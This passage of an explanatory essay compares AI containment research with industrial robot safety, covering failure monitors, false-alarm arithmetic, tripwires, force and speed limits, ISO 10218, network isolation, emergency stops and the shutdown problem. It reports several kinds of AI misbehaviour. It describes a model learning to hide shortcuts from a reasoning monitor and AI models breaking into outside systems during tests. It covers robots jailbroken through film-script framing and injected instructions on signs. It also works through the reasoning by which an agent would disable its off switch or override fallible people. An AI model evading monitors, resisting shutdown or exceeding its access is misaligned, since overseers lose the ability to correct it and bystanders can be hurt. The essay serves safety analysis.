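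Sentinel's formal guarantee again covers only false alarms, and only those from the disagreement score. Agia and colleagues set the real robot's threshold from 10 successful runs, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. By the counting argument above, the lowest rate that 10 runs can guarantee is about 9%. The video model also took 14 seconds on average to respond, and the cart from the earlier example would travel 28 metres in that time. Agia and colleagues use the model only for failures that don't need an immediate response.

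Newer monitors are better at telling an unfamiliar situation from a failing robot. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a monitor based on the robot model's uncertainty correctly raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors that react to anything new. Evidence from real robots is still thin. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a score of 84 on the same 50-to-100 scale for a physical robot, with 13% false alarms, but the plausible range for that score is 64 to 100.

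Access to a model's internal features may also become a problem. Dong and colleagues found that papers in which a general-purpose AI agent operates the robot itself rose from about 1% of robotics papers in early 2026 to 4.5% in October. A factory that rents such a model over the internet usually can't read these features, so the factory would depend on the model's maker to run a monitor like *SAFE*.

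For all these monitors, failure means not completing the task, so a robot that delivers the cup but hits someone on the way has succeeded. The engineers said the humanoid that kicked a boy in Urumqi was performing its routine correctly, so a monitor trained on successful performances would probably not have flagged the kick. These monitors protect bystanders indirectly, by detecting task failures that also make the robot dangerous.

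### Written rules enforced by a separate component

Another kind of monitor checks what the robot is about to do against written rules. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), a person states rules in English, such as not entering the kitchen before the bathroom. A language model translates each rule into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time, and an expert checks the translation. An ordinary program then tests every action the robot's planner proposes. If an action would break a rule, the program blocks it and sends the planner the reason, and the planner proposes another action.

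In simulated household tasks, the robot obeyed all the rules in every run when experts had checked the translations. Without the check, it obeyed them all in 84% of runs in a simple room-navigation test and 94% in a test with more varied tasks. When the researchers only put the rules in the planner's instructions, the figure was 56% in both tests. On a physical robot with up to ten rules at once, the figure was 100% with the separate component and 34% with instructions alone.

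The 100% is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the program blocks every action it knows is against the rules. Yang and colleagues assumed that the robot's information about the world was correct, and in the physical test they also assumed no mechanical failures. A rule against touching the stove doesn't help if the robot mistakes the stove for a table, or if a worn joint makes its hand touch the stove by accident.

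*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which starts from three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. A language model uses these rules and the robot's current map to write specific prohibitions, such as not driving to the spot where a person is standing. This model never receives the user's messages, so a malicious user can't use them to manipulate it. A program then checks the robot's plan against the prohibitions and replaces any plan that breaks one.

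In simulation, RoboGuard cut the share of harmful requests that produced unsafe plans from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all its safe tasks. Attackers had designed those requests to get past the planner's own refusals. When users asked plainly for something harmful, the planner alone produced an unsafe plan only 1.3% of the time, and RoboGuard reduced that to 0.2%. So the large improvement matters for a robot that takes instructions from strangers, but much less for a palletiser behind a fence.

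Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always obeys the prohibitions, but not that the prohibitions are the right ones. Most of the remaining failures came from errors in the prohibitions. In some tests, for example, the language model had to recognise that a hammer can also be a weapon. The robot's map must also be accurate. In the September palletiser death, one worker restarted the machine because he believed the other had left. If a robot's map similarly omits someone who is still there, its rules about people won't apply to them.

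A plan that was safe at the start can become unsafe while the robot carries it out. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts permission checks, monitoring and recovery in a layer outside the AI agent, which keeps checking while the robot works. In simulation, this layer detected 61.3% of violations that arose after the robot had started. Versions of earlier methods that filter plans beforehand, including one modelled on RoboGuard, detected none. This result may understate RoboGuard's ability, because Ravichandran and colleagues rechecked plans on their physical robot as its map changed.

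### How many alarms are real

Dangerous failures are rare in a working factory, so even a good monitor is frustrating to use because most of its alarms are false. Suppose one task in 10,000 ends in a dangerous failure, and a monitor detects 95% of these failures while raising false alarms in 1% of safe tasks. In a million tasks, it catches 95 of the 100 dangerous failures and raises 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 safe tasks. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about one in 106, are real.

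The table shows how this changes with the false-alarm rate for a robot that does 1,000 tasks a day. The detection rate is 95% in every row.

| False alarms in safe tasks | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 26.5% | 265 | 1 in 2,790 |
| 13% | 130 | 1 in 1,369 |
| 5% | 50 | 1 in 527 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 1 every ten days | about 1 in 2 |

The top row is plausible. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues built a monitor in the style of *SAFE*, set its threshold for 5% false alarms, and measured an average of 26.5% on new runs. The bottom row is hard to reach with the threshold method described earlier, because a guarantee of 0.01% would need about 10,000 successful runs instead of 19.

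Requiring two monitors to agree is a cheaper way to cut false alarms. If each has the 1% and 95% rates above and their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm in 0.01% of safe tasks and both will detect about 90% of dangerous failures. Nearly half of the joint alarms will be real. Two monitors that share a camera don't have independent errors, though, so the improvement would be smaller.

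An acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what is lost when an alarm interrupts the robot. In the *RESCUE* simulations, an alarm reset the robot, and the only benefit was the time saved by ending an attempt that would have failed anyway. One monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress, saved so little time per real failure that one false alarm cancelled the benefit of about 14 correct ones. To save time overall, it had to keep false alarms below about 1% of successful runs, but it raised them in 7%. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would stop saving time once false alarms exceeded 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. All the failures in these simulations were robots running out of time, so the figures shouldn't be used to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent a hand injury.

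When a failure could injure someone, the cost of false alarms has to be weighed against the harm prevented. If a false alarm costs $20 in lost production and one alarm in 106 is real, a factory loses about $2,100 to false alarms for each dangerous failure it catches. The Ohio claims averaged about $7,700, so the monitor would pay for itself in compensation alone if every dangerous failure would otherwise injure someone, but not if only one in ten would. Compensation is a poor measure of the harm of a crushed hand, and many factories would reasonably pay the difference. But they would get more for their money by making each alarm cheaper, for example by having the robot only slow down for two seconds, in which case ten false alarms a day would hardly matter.

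### What containment research adds

Containment researchers want a monitor to be independent of the system it watches, because a capable AI might mislead or disable a monitor it could influence. An ordinary robot won't try to do either, but independence still helps because a monitor that depends on the robot can repeat its mistakes. *SAFE*, for example, reads the internal features of the model it is judging. If someone knocks the camera out of alignment, the model and the monitor both rely on the same misleading images.

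A fault that affects both the robot and its monitor can undo much of the protection. If a robot fails dangerously once in 10,000 tasks and the monitor detects 95% of those failures, one gets past the monitor about every 200,000 tasks. If half of the failures come from a camera fault that also blinds the monitor, and it still detects 95% of the rest, one gets past about every 19,000 tasks.

For an ordinary robot, the most valuable kind of independence is a separate sensor, ideally with its own power supply. Containment research often emphasises a separate model or a protected channel, which helps less against a dirty lens. In RoboGuard, for example, the rule-writing model is well protected from users, but Ravichandran and colleagues used GPT-4o for both that model and the planner it checks. If GPT-4o doesn't recognise an object as dangerous, both may overlook it.

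Containment researchers also warn against training a system on its monitor's verdicts. If training rewards lower warning scores, the system can learn to fail less often or to fail in ways the monitor doesn't detect, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. Lower warning scores after training therefore don't show that the system is safer.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, gives an example. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have thought the problem was mostly going away. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalising its models' written reasoning.

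The example concerns a language model, and I know of no equivalent measurement for a robot arm. But the mechanism doesn't require a wish to deceive, so there is good reason to apply the rule to any robot whose maker keeps training it. The rule may matter most for monitors like *SAFE*, since further training changes the internal features they read. For a robot that never learns after delivery, the rule matters only while its maker is training it.

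Following the rule takes little extra work. The maker can use one set of checks for training and keep the monitor that raises alarms out of training. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar separation for robots that improve themselves. The robot may have its own procedure for deciding which changes to keep, but the outside evaluator should judge any change to that procedure.

Rajaprakash and colleagues suggest having people step in when the team's monitor raises an alarm, then training the robot on those corrections. This is probably much safer than rewarding a low warning score, since the robot learns from what a person did. But it learns only from failures the monitor detects. After a few rounds, most remaining failures will be ones the monitor misses, so the monitor will detect a smaller share of failures even though the robot has improved. Developers can check for this by having people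 review a random sample of runs in which no alarm sounded.

Monitors that search a model's reasoning for signs of deception are the least useful kind for an ordinary robot. They could sometimes help by accident, for instance if a planner's output includes the assumption that the area is empty and the monitor also looks for unsafe assumptions. A sensor that checks whether the area is empty would be more reliable, and it would also work on a robot that produces no written reasoning.

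## Automatic trips and limits on what a robot can do

A tripwire is triggered by a preset condition, such as a broken beam of light, regardless of how well the robot is working. A capability limit, such as weak motors in an arm, applies all the time. In the rough count from the Korean accidents, a tripwire that detects people could have acted in at most half of the cases, and a limit on force and speed in at most nine in ten. The share of that protection a factory gets depends mostly on distances, times and forces, which engineers can calculate.

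### Tripwires in AI tests and around robots

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) describes tripwires that shut down an AI system when they detect a sign of malfunction or danger. Semantic tripwires respond to the system's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its testers. Technical tripwires respond to how the program runs, such as an unexpected network connection, and work the same way whatever algorithm the system uses. The paper recommended that researchers concentrate on technical tripwires because nobody knew yet which algorithms a general AI would use. That advice is now partly out of date, since developers can search a model's written reasoning.

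A light curtain is a technical tripwire in this sense, because it works the same way whatever program the robot runs. A laser scanner covers an area of floor in the same way, and it can act in stages. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a scanner with an outer warning field, where the robot slows, and an inner protective field, where it stops. Between the two edges the speed falls in a straight line:

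v = v₀ × (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

Here v₀ is the robot's normal speed, d is the distance between the person and the robot, d₀ is the edge of the protective field and d₁ is the edge of the warning field. If the edges are at 1 and 2 metres and the normal speed is 1 metre per second, the robot slows to half a metre per second when a person is 1.5 metres away. If someone briefly enters the warning field, the factory loses a few seconds but doesn't have to restart the robot.

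Collision detection acts later, once the robot has touched something. Sensors in the joints measure torque, or turning force, and the arm stops when the torque exceeds what its own movement requires. This can keep the arm from continuing to push, though it can't prevent the initial impact.

Both fields use automatic trips because people react too slowly. In *Catching Treacherous Turn* (2021), Turchin suggests that if an AI system decides to turn against its owners, the decision might be readable for as little as a millisecond before the system learns to hide it. When a person steps under a robot arm, there is more time to react, but still much less than an operator needs to notice and find the stop button.

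*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* called for research on hiding tripwires so that an AI could not study them to find a way around, even if it could read all of its own memory. Around robots, hiding a tripwire would be a mistake. Workers will usually stay outside a warning field if its edge is painted on the floor, but they will keep stopping the line by accident if they can't see it. Methods for concealing tripwires are therefore of almost no use for ordinary robots.

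The same paper warned that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to raise false alarms, with disastrous results. That warning does apply to ordinary robots, because this already happens in factories. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) lists guards and interlocks that workers could easily bypass among the main causes of the 77 accidents in the OSHA reports.

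### What the 2025 standard took over

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as its maker sells it, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. Until the revision, the detailed rules for people and robots sharing a space were in a separate document from 2016, ISO/TS 15066. According to its introduction, the new edition of Part 2 incorporates "most of the requirements" of that document (ISO, 2025).

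*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formulas for the distance between a person and a moving robot are now in Annex L, which is binding, and that the limits on force and pressure, which cover 29 regions of the body, moved to Annex M with their values unchanged. Annex M is officially only guidance, but the binding text refers to it and requires the company that installs the robot to measure contact forces.

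The revision also dropped the term "collaborative robot". Only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings, can now count as collaborative. The change is sensible because an arm that moves gently is still dangerous if it is holding a knife. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, warn that people who believe collaborative robots are inherently safe may not control them adequately.

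These rules apply only in industry. The ISO standard excludes household products, medical uses and service robots that the public can approach, and does not cover hazards from a robot driving around on a mobile platform. It would not have applied to the humanoid that kicked a boy in Urumqi. In Europe, conflicting national standards may also remain in place for a few more months. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the Slovak edition, states that European countries have until March 2027 to withdraw them.

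### How far away a trip must act

The separation formula adds up everything that can close the gap between a person and a robot before the robot has stopped. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* writes it in terms of speeds and times. With the reaction times combined into one, it is

S = (v_r + v_h) × t_r + (v_r/2 + v_h) × t_s + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The reaction time t_r runs until the brakes engage, and the stopping time t_s runs from then until the robot stops. The robot's average speed during braking is half of v_r, because its speed falls steadily to zero. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the field before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

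Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot stops 0.3 seconds later. The gap closes by 2.6 × 0.1 = 0.26 metres during the reaction and by 2.1 × 0.3 = 0.63 metres during braking. The system must therefore begin to react when the person is 0.89 metres away, plus the margins C and Z.

If a large AI model takes one second to decide whether to stop, the reaction time becomes 1.1 seconds. The gap then closes by 2.86 metres before braking starts, and the total is 3.49 metres. The table shows the effect for an arm that reaches 1 metre in every direction. The longest time in the table is the average response time of the video model in the Sentinel monitor.

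| Reaction time | Distance before margins | Floor area to keep clear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.9 m | 11 m² |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.9 m | 27 m² |
| 1.1 seconds | 3.5 m | 63 m² |
| 14 seconds | 37 m | about 4,500 m² |

Few factories can spare 63 square metres for one small arm. Slowing the robot doesn't solve the problem, because most of the distance comes from the person walking towards it. With a reaction time of 1.1 seconds, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.24 metres before the robot has stopped, even if the robot was barely moving. A model this slow therefore cannot serve as the automatic trip, however good its judgement.

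Current vision systems fall between these cases. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, tested four neural networks that find people in camera images and slow a robot when someone comes close. The networks' longest delays ranged from 0.305 to 0.812 seconds. A walking person covers 0.49 metres in the shorter time and 1.30 metres in the longer.

The slowest network was still useful because it located separate parts of the body more accurately than the other networks did. The robot could slow down according to which part was closest, and it finished a screwdriving task in 22.8 seconds, compared with 27.0 seconds when a laser scanner controlled its speed. However, Bricher and Müller tested only one person on one task, and they say the system is not ready to protect workers. A factory could keep a fast scanner as the trip and use the slower network only to set how much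 the robot slows further out. This would lose part of the time saving, which came from replacing the scanner's cautious distances, but whether the robot stops would no longer depend on the network.

Better prediction can also reduce unnecessary stops. Standard systems assume that a person keeps moving at a constant speed. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) also used the person's acceleration to calculate how close the person would get while the robot braked. In simulated and real tests, the robot strayed 63% less from its planned path with one of their two methods than with the other. This was ordinary robotics research using barrier functions, and it needed no theory of how an AI might misbehave.

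### Limits on force and pressure

A robot that works within arm's reach of a person can't keep the distances in the table, so engineers limit how hard it can press or hit. ISO/TS 15066 sets these limits roughly where pain begins, well before injury. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* gives the limits for the face as 65 newtons of force, about the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object, and 110 newtons per square centimetre of pressure.

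A robot has to meet both limits, and the shape of what it is holding determines which it reaches first. With a contact area of about 0.6 square centimetres, the robot would reach both limits at 65 newtons. A padded surface of 4 square centimetres would reach the force limit first, but a tool tip of 0.1 square centimetres would reach the pressure limit at only 11 newtons. Changing the tool can therefore make a previously acceptable arm unsafe, even if its software stays the same.

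The researchers in the sheltered workshops set their robot's collision detection to trip at a torque of 25 newton-metres. A push 0.8 metres from the joint produces that torque at 31 newtons, less than half the limit for the face. At 0.2 metres, the push would have to reach 125 newtons before the arm stopped, almost twice the limit. The researchers therefore placed the robot so that it was stretched out when it came closest to the participant. Anyone who copies the torque setting without the layout may get much less protection.

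In a fast collision, the force can pass the limit before the arm has had time to stop. The robot's speed therefore needs a limit as well. Zanella and colleagues show how to calculate it by treating the body as a weight behind a spring. When the flesh is most compressed, the robot and the body part are moving together, and the energy that the collision has taken out of their movement is stored in the flesh. Setting this energy equal to the most that the flesh can store without exceeding the force limit gives

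v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Here F_max is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the flesh, and m_R and m_H are the masses of the robot and the body part that take part in the collision. ISO/TS 15066 uses 2 kilograms for a forearm. If, for illustration, the force limit is 150 newtons and the stiffness is 40,000 newtons per metre, a robot with an effective mass of 8 kilograms could hit a forearm at up to 0.59 metres per second without exceeding the limit, and one of 2 kilograms at up to 0.75.

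These speeds are too high if the forearm is resting against a fixture, because the forearm can't move away and the flesh absorbs all the energy. The term 1/m_H then drops out of the formula, and the limits fall to 0.27 and 0.53 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 does not treat this case separately in its formula, and only sets lower force limits for slow, sustained pressure than for a brief blow. They recommend the stricter calculation wherever a robot could trap someone. Since trapping and crushing caused more than half of the Korean accidents, the stricter calculation seems worth the lost speed in most cells.

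The limits are based on fairly narrow evidence. Zanella and colleagues trace them mainly to pain tests on 100 healthy adults at the University of Mainz, together with earlier recommendations. So the limits give little information about what is safe for children or frail people, who are most likely to meet a robot at home or at a public show.

Tests of force and speed limits are encouraging. Hamrikova and colleagues describe experiments by the German Aerospace Center in which robots struck soft tissue with screwdrivers, knives and needles. Without collision detection, the tools caused deep cuts and punctures. With the limits active, the researchers saw no injuries. They still concluded that robots sharing a space with people should not carry sharp tools. This is wise because a cut needs very little force.

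These limits make tasks take longer. In Bricher and Müller's task, the speed limits ranged from 50 millimetres per second for the head to 200 for the thighs, while the robot could move at 1,600. The task took 27.0 seconds with a laser scanner to detect people, and 35.1 seconds with no sensor, when the robot always moved at the lowest limit.

### A weak, slow arm is safer whatever went wrong

The 2025 standard allows less reliable safety functions on small, weak robots. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a robot belongs to Class I if its arm weighs no more than 10 kilograms, exerts no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Safety functions on larger robots must normally meet a reliability level called PL d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Class I robots need only PL b, which allows up to one per 100,000 hours.

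The leniency makes sense because failed controls do less harm when the arm is weak. A 10-kilogram mass moving at 250 millimetres per second has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy. At 1.6 metres per second it has 12.8 joules, about 41 times as much, because energy grows with the square of speed. Limiting energy is the clearest case of carry-over between containment and ordinary robot safety, because it protects the person equally well whether the cause is a worn encoder, a programming mistake, a bad update or an AI system trying to cause harm.

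AI safety researchers have found this kind of limit harder to define. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) designed an interlock to limit an AI agent's power and called this goal "somewhat under-explored". A robot engineer can measure an arm's force with a gauge, but someone first has to decide what counts as power for an agent that writes code or sends messages. A good definition would help with software agents but add little for robot arms, whose force engineers can already measure.

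Force limits don't help with hazards that need no force. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives the example of a robot pouring boiling water. The movement is the same whether the water goes into a mug or over a child's hand. A weak robot can also release energy stored in its surroundings. If a Class I arm pushes a 5-kilogram box off a shelf 1.5 metres high, the box hits the floor with about 74 joules, more than 200 times the energy of the arm at full speed. Engineers therefore have to limit what the robot handles and where it works, as well as how hard it pushes.

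### Limits on intelligence and data

Some containment proposals limit how well a system can think. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi, 2018) proposes restricting an AI's computing power and memory, and making it deliberately worse at certain tasks, so that its abilities don't far exceed a human's. Turchin suggests randomly changing a neural network's weights so that it can't carry out a long and complicated plan. Its answers would get worse, but for some tasks, such as proving theorems, people could check each answer before using it.

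A robot's movement has to be checked before it hits someone. Random errors in the network that controls an arm could put its gripper out of place, much as a worn encoder does. Turchin acknowledges that a system too limited to threaten the world might still be "locally unsafe", like a self-driving car that has an accident. Robot owners mainly need to prevent these local accidents.

Less computing power can also make a robot worse at detecting people. If a cap doubled the 0.812-second delay of Bricher and Müller's slowest network, a walking person would cover 2.6 metres before the robot responded, instead of 1.3. Choosing a simpler network is not a reliable solution, because the simplest of the four failed to detect a person at all in some poses. When it did detect someone, its depth errors could reach 40 centimetres over the whole working range, compared with 15 for the slowest network. Within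 4 metres the simpler methods measured depth slightly better, but a robot that fails to detect a person is still dangerous.

Withholding data can have the same effect. A containment researcher may want to keep information about people away from an AI system so that it can't learn to manipulate them. But a robot that lacks images of people kneeling, reaching into machines and wearing bulky protective clothing may not recognise them in the factory. Leaving out private conversations and passwords doesn't cause this problem, so the limit has to specify which kinds of data to withhold.

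Turchin also proposes using a powerful AI only a limited number of times. If each use has a one in 10,000 chance of a terrible error, there is about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one. At the same error rate, a robot that does 1,000 tasks a day has only about a 5% chance of getting through a month without one. This limit may suit a system that answers a few difficult scientific questions, but it can't protect people around a machine that works all day.

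### Cutting the network link

Isolation is an old idea in containment, and it can help an ordinary robot too, because an intruder can't use a network to take over a robot that isn't connected to one. But a disconnected robot also can't download security patches, and an expert can't diagnose its faults from a distance. Updating 200 robots by hand at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours of a technician's time, so a disconnected fleet is likely to run old software with known flaws.

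Losing remote help may also send more people into the robot's working area. Most of the robot deaths in the US census happened during maintenance, and an expert might have diagnosed some of those faults from outside the fence. A technician would still have to go in to replace a broken part, so we don't know how many deaths remote help would prevent. But a factory that cuts off remote access to protect against hackers should weigh the danger of any extra visits.

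Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard requires companies to assess cyber threats and protect against unauthorised access. The company that installs the robot must also tell the owner about the robot's firewalls and the updates it needs. The standard sets rules for when someone may operate the robot remotely and when local control takes priority. A factory can go further by keeping the safety controller off the network while the rest of the robot stays connected, or by having someone on site open the connection only during updates.

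Isolation doesn't stop every attack on a robot that uses a large AI model. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that place written instructions in view of the robot's camera, so that the model mistakes them for commands. A robot with no network connection could still follow malicious instructions on a sign. A force limit or a fixed working area would reduce the harm however the instructions arrived.

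Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that a misconfiguration had connected Claude models to the internet during tests, and that the models had broken into real outside systems. A robot cell with a bypassed interlock is similar, because people rely on a barrier that no longer works. Workers usually bypass an interlock on purpose, while the AI tests were connected to the internet by mistake, but in both cases someone has to test the barrier itself. A factory can open the gate at the start of a shift and check that the robot stops, and an AI laboratory can try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before it starts the model.

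Robot engineers have another check that would suit AI tests. The 2025 standard calls for a checksum, a short number calculated from all of a robot's safety settings. If it differs from the approved number, the engineers know that somebody has changed a setting, even if the robot seems to work normally. The checksum wouldn't reveal a setting that was wrong from the beginning, so the laboratory would still need to test the connection.

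### Can a capable system work around a fixed limit?

The main objection to fixed limits is that a capable system may find a way around them. Turchin thinks containment could work for an AI of roughly human ability but would eventually fail against one far more intelligent. Even current robots show part of the problem. Barez and colleagues found that AI-controlled robots refused openly malicious commands but accepted harmful ones presented as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds of people as the best places for an explosive device. This limit depended on the model's own interpretation of a request, and rewording the request was enough to get past it.

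A physical limit works whether or not the AI cooperates. If a robot's motor can produce only enough torque for a 50-newton push, the robot can't push with 500 newtons, whatever the AI plans. Barez recommends safety layers of this kind, which work even when the AI is wrong, including a physical emergency brake and zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter. How the robot should behave after an emergency stop is a separate problem.

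The reply is strong for motors, fences and mechanical end stops, but weaker for software limits. The 2025 standard lets engineers define a robot's working area in software and change it while the robot runs. Such a limit is only as reliable as the protection of its settings. If the AI model that plans the robot's movements can also write to the safety controller, a capable system could raise its own speed limit, and a faulty program could do the same by accident. Denying the model write access to the settings protects against both.

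Another weakness of zones that move with a person is that the robot has to know where the person is. Barez's proposal doesn't rely on the AI model to judge whether a movement is safe, but it still needs a sensor to find the child in the kitchen. A fixed zone on a factory floor can confine the arm without such a sensor, but it would suit a home robot poorly, because a home robot has to work wherever people live.

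A self-improving system could also cause harm without breaking any limit, for instance by asking a person to raise the speed or remove a guard. With an ordinary robot, a supervisor may raise the speed unasked because an order is late. A hard upper speed limit that nobody on the shift can change protects against unsafe increases in both cases. It also stops the supervisor from raising the speed for a good reason, so engineers have to choose a limit that still lets the factory meet demand on its busiest day.

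## Emergency stops and machines that accept being shut down

A limit on force or speed can make a collision milder, but it doesn't free someone the machine has already trapped. For that, a person has to be able to stop the machine. Robot engineers fit a red button that cuts power to the motors whatever the program is doing. Containment researchers ask what happens when the machine's controller can anticipate the button and has a task it can't finish once the button is pressed. They want such a system to accept being shut down, which is part of what they mean by corrigibility.

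### How an emergency stop works

The emergency stop sits in a circuit that must stay closed for the motors to run. Pressing the button opens the circuit, and heavy switches then disconnect the motors. Most arms have brakes that are held open by electricity and clamped shut by springs when the power goes off. In the manual for its IRB 2600 arm, ABB defines the emergency stop as a state that overrides every other control and disconnects all power except the supply for releasing the brakes by hand. Rescuers may need that supply to move the arm off somebody.

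An international standard for the electrical equipment of machines sorts stops into three categories. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* explains how the company's arms use them.

| Category | What happens | When the arm uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | A fault, or a safety limit exceeded |
| 1 | The arm brakes under control, then loses power | Someone presses the emergency stop |
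| 2 | The arm brakes under control and keeps power to hold its position | Someone crosses a light curtain |

A category 0 stop cuts power without delay, but a heavy arm that loses power in mid-swing may leave its planned path. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path but relies on the motors for a moment longer. ABB's arm uses category 0 unless the owner changes the setting, although the manual states a preference for category 1.

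The stop on a Universal Robots arm has two independent channels that check each other, so a single fault, such as a contact welded shut, can't disable it. The company certifies the stop to PL d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or less than one in 167 years for a robot that runs 6,000 hours a year. If workers also test the button every eight hours, a hidden fault lasts four hours on average before they find it, so the chance that the button won't work in an emergency is at most about four in a million.

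Restarting a machine after an emergency stop takes a separate decision. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, the stop command must last until someone deliberately releases the button, and releasing it must only allow a restart, not cause one. On ABB's arm, a worker has to reset the button and then press another one to turn the motors on. The regulation also requires either that the operator can check from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone, or that the machine can't start while somebody is there. Where neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get out. Any of these measures might have saved the man who died in the Goseong palletiser.

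Technicians who move a robot from inside its working area can hold a switch with three positions. The robot moves only while they press the switch halfway, so it stops if they let go in surprise or clench their hand in panic. The switch addresses a weakness of the red button, which a frightened person has to find and hit. Universal Robots says the 2025 edition of the robot standard makes this switch compulsory.

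Even an emergency stop button that works perfectly helps only if somebody presses it in time. If a worker sees a colleague step under a robot arm and takes two seconds to reach the button, an arm moving at 1 metre per second will already have travelled 2 metres. The regulation therefore allows emergency stops to back up other safeguards but not to replace them.

### Why an agent might prevent its own shutdown

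An ordinary robot program has no representation of the emergency stop, so it can't plan around it. An AI agent that predicts the results of its actions might. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.8. If it disables the switch, and doing so adds a 5% chance of failure, its expected reward is 0.95. An agent that picks the action with the higher expected reward will disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death or instinct to survive.

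*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and three colleagues, describes the kind of agent they wanted. Thorstad lists its four properties in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). The agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as the agent changes.

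The European machinery regulation already contains similar requirements. Nothing may prevent any machine from stopping once somebody has commanded it to, and people must be able to correct a machine whose behaviour evolves by itself at all times. But the regulation requires manufacturers to design machines this way, while Soares and colleagues wanted the agent's own goals to produce the same result.

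The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for being switched off as well, but the reward must exactly match the value of carrying on. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of finishing the task, so that carrying on is worth 0.9. If the reward for shutdown is 0.8, the agent still gains by preventing shutdown. If it is 0.95, the agent gains by pressing its own button and never doing the work. The right reward also changes whenever the agent's prospects do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) later summarized the work of Soares and colleagues as making a robot, at best, indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. An indifferent robot also has no reason to repair a broken button.

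The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version in 2024. His theorem covers agents that meet six conditions, most of them standard assumptions about rational choice, such as never preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If such an agent can influence its shutdown button, it reliably prevents the press when it prefers what it expects to happen without one. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it reliably causes one. Thorstad mainly criticizes the condition that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

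### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a goal that would give a robot a reason to keep its off switch working. In their game, the robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose a robot is about to move a pallet. It estimates a 70% chance that the move will be worth 10 points to the person and a 30% chance that it will do 20 points of harm, perhaps because the pallet is supporting a stack behind it. The person knows which is true.

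| Robot's choice | Move is useful (70%) | Move is harmful (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the pallet without asking | +10 | −20 | +1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person to decide | +10 | 0 | +7 |

Waiting is best by 6 points because the person stops the robot only when the move would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could do either good or harm.

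But people make mistakes. If the person in the example makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 7 − 13e points, which is still better than moving without asking as long as e is below 46%. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the move is useful, moving without asking is worth 9.7 points and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot should ignore the person if they are wrong more than about 2% of the time. A confident robot therefore has a reason to disable its switch around fallible people, even if its confidence is misplaced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference isn't always right. For example, they say a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

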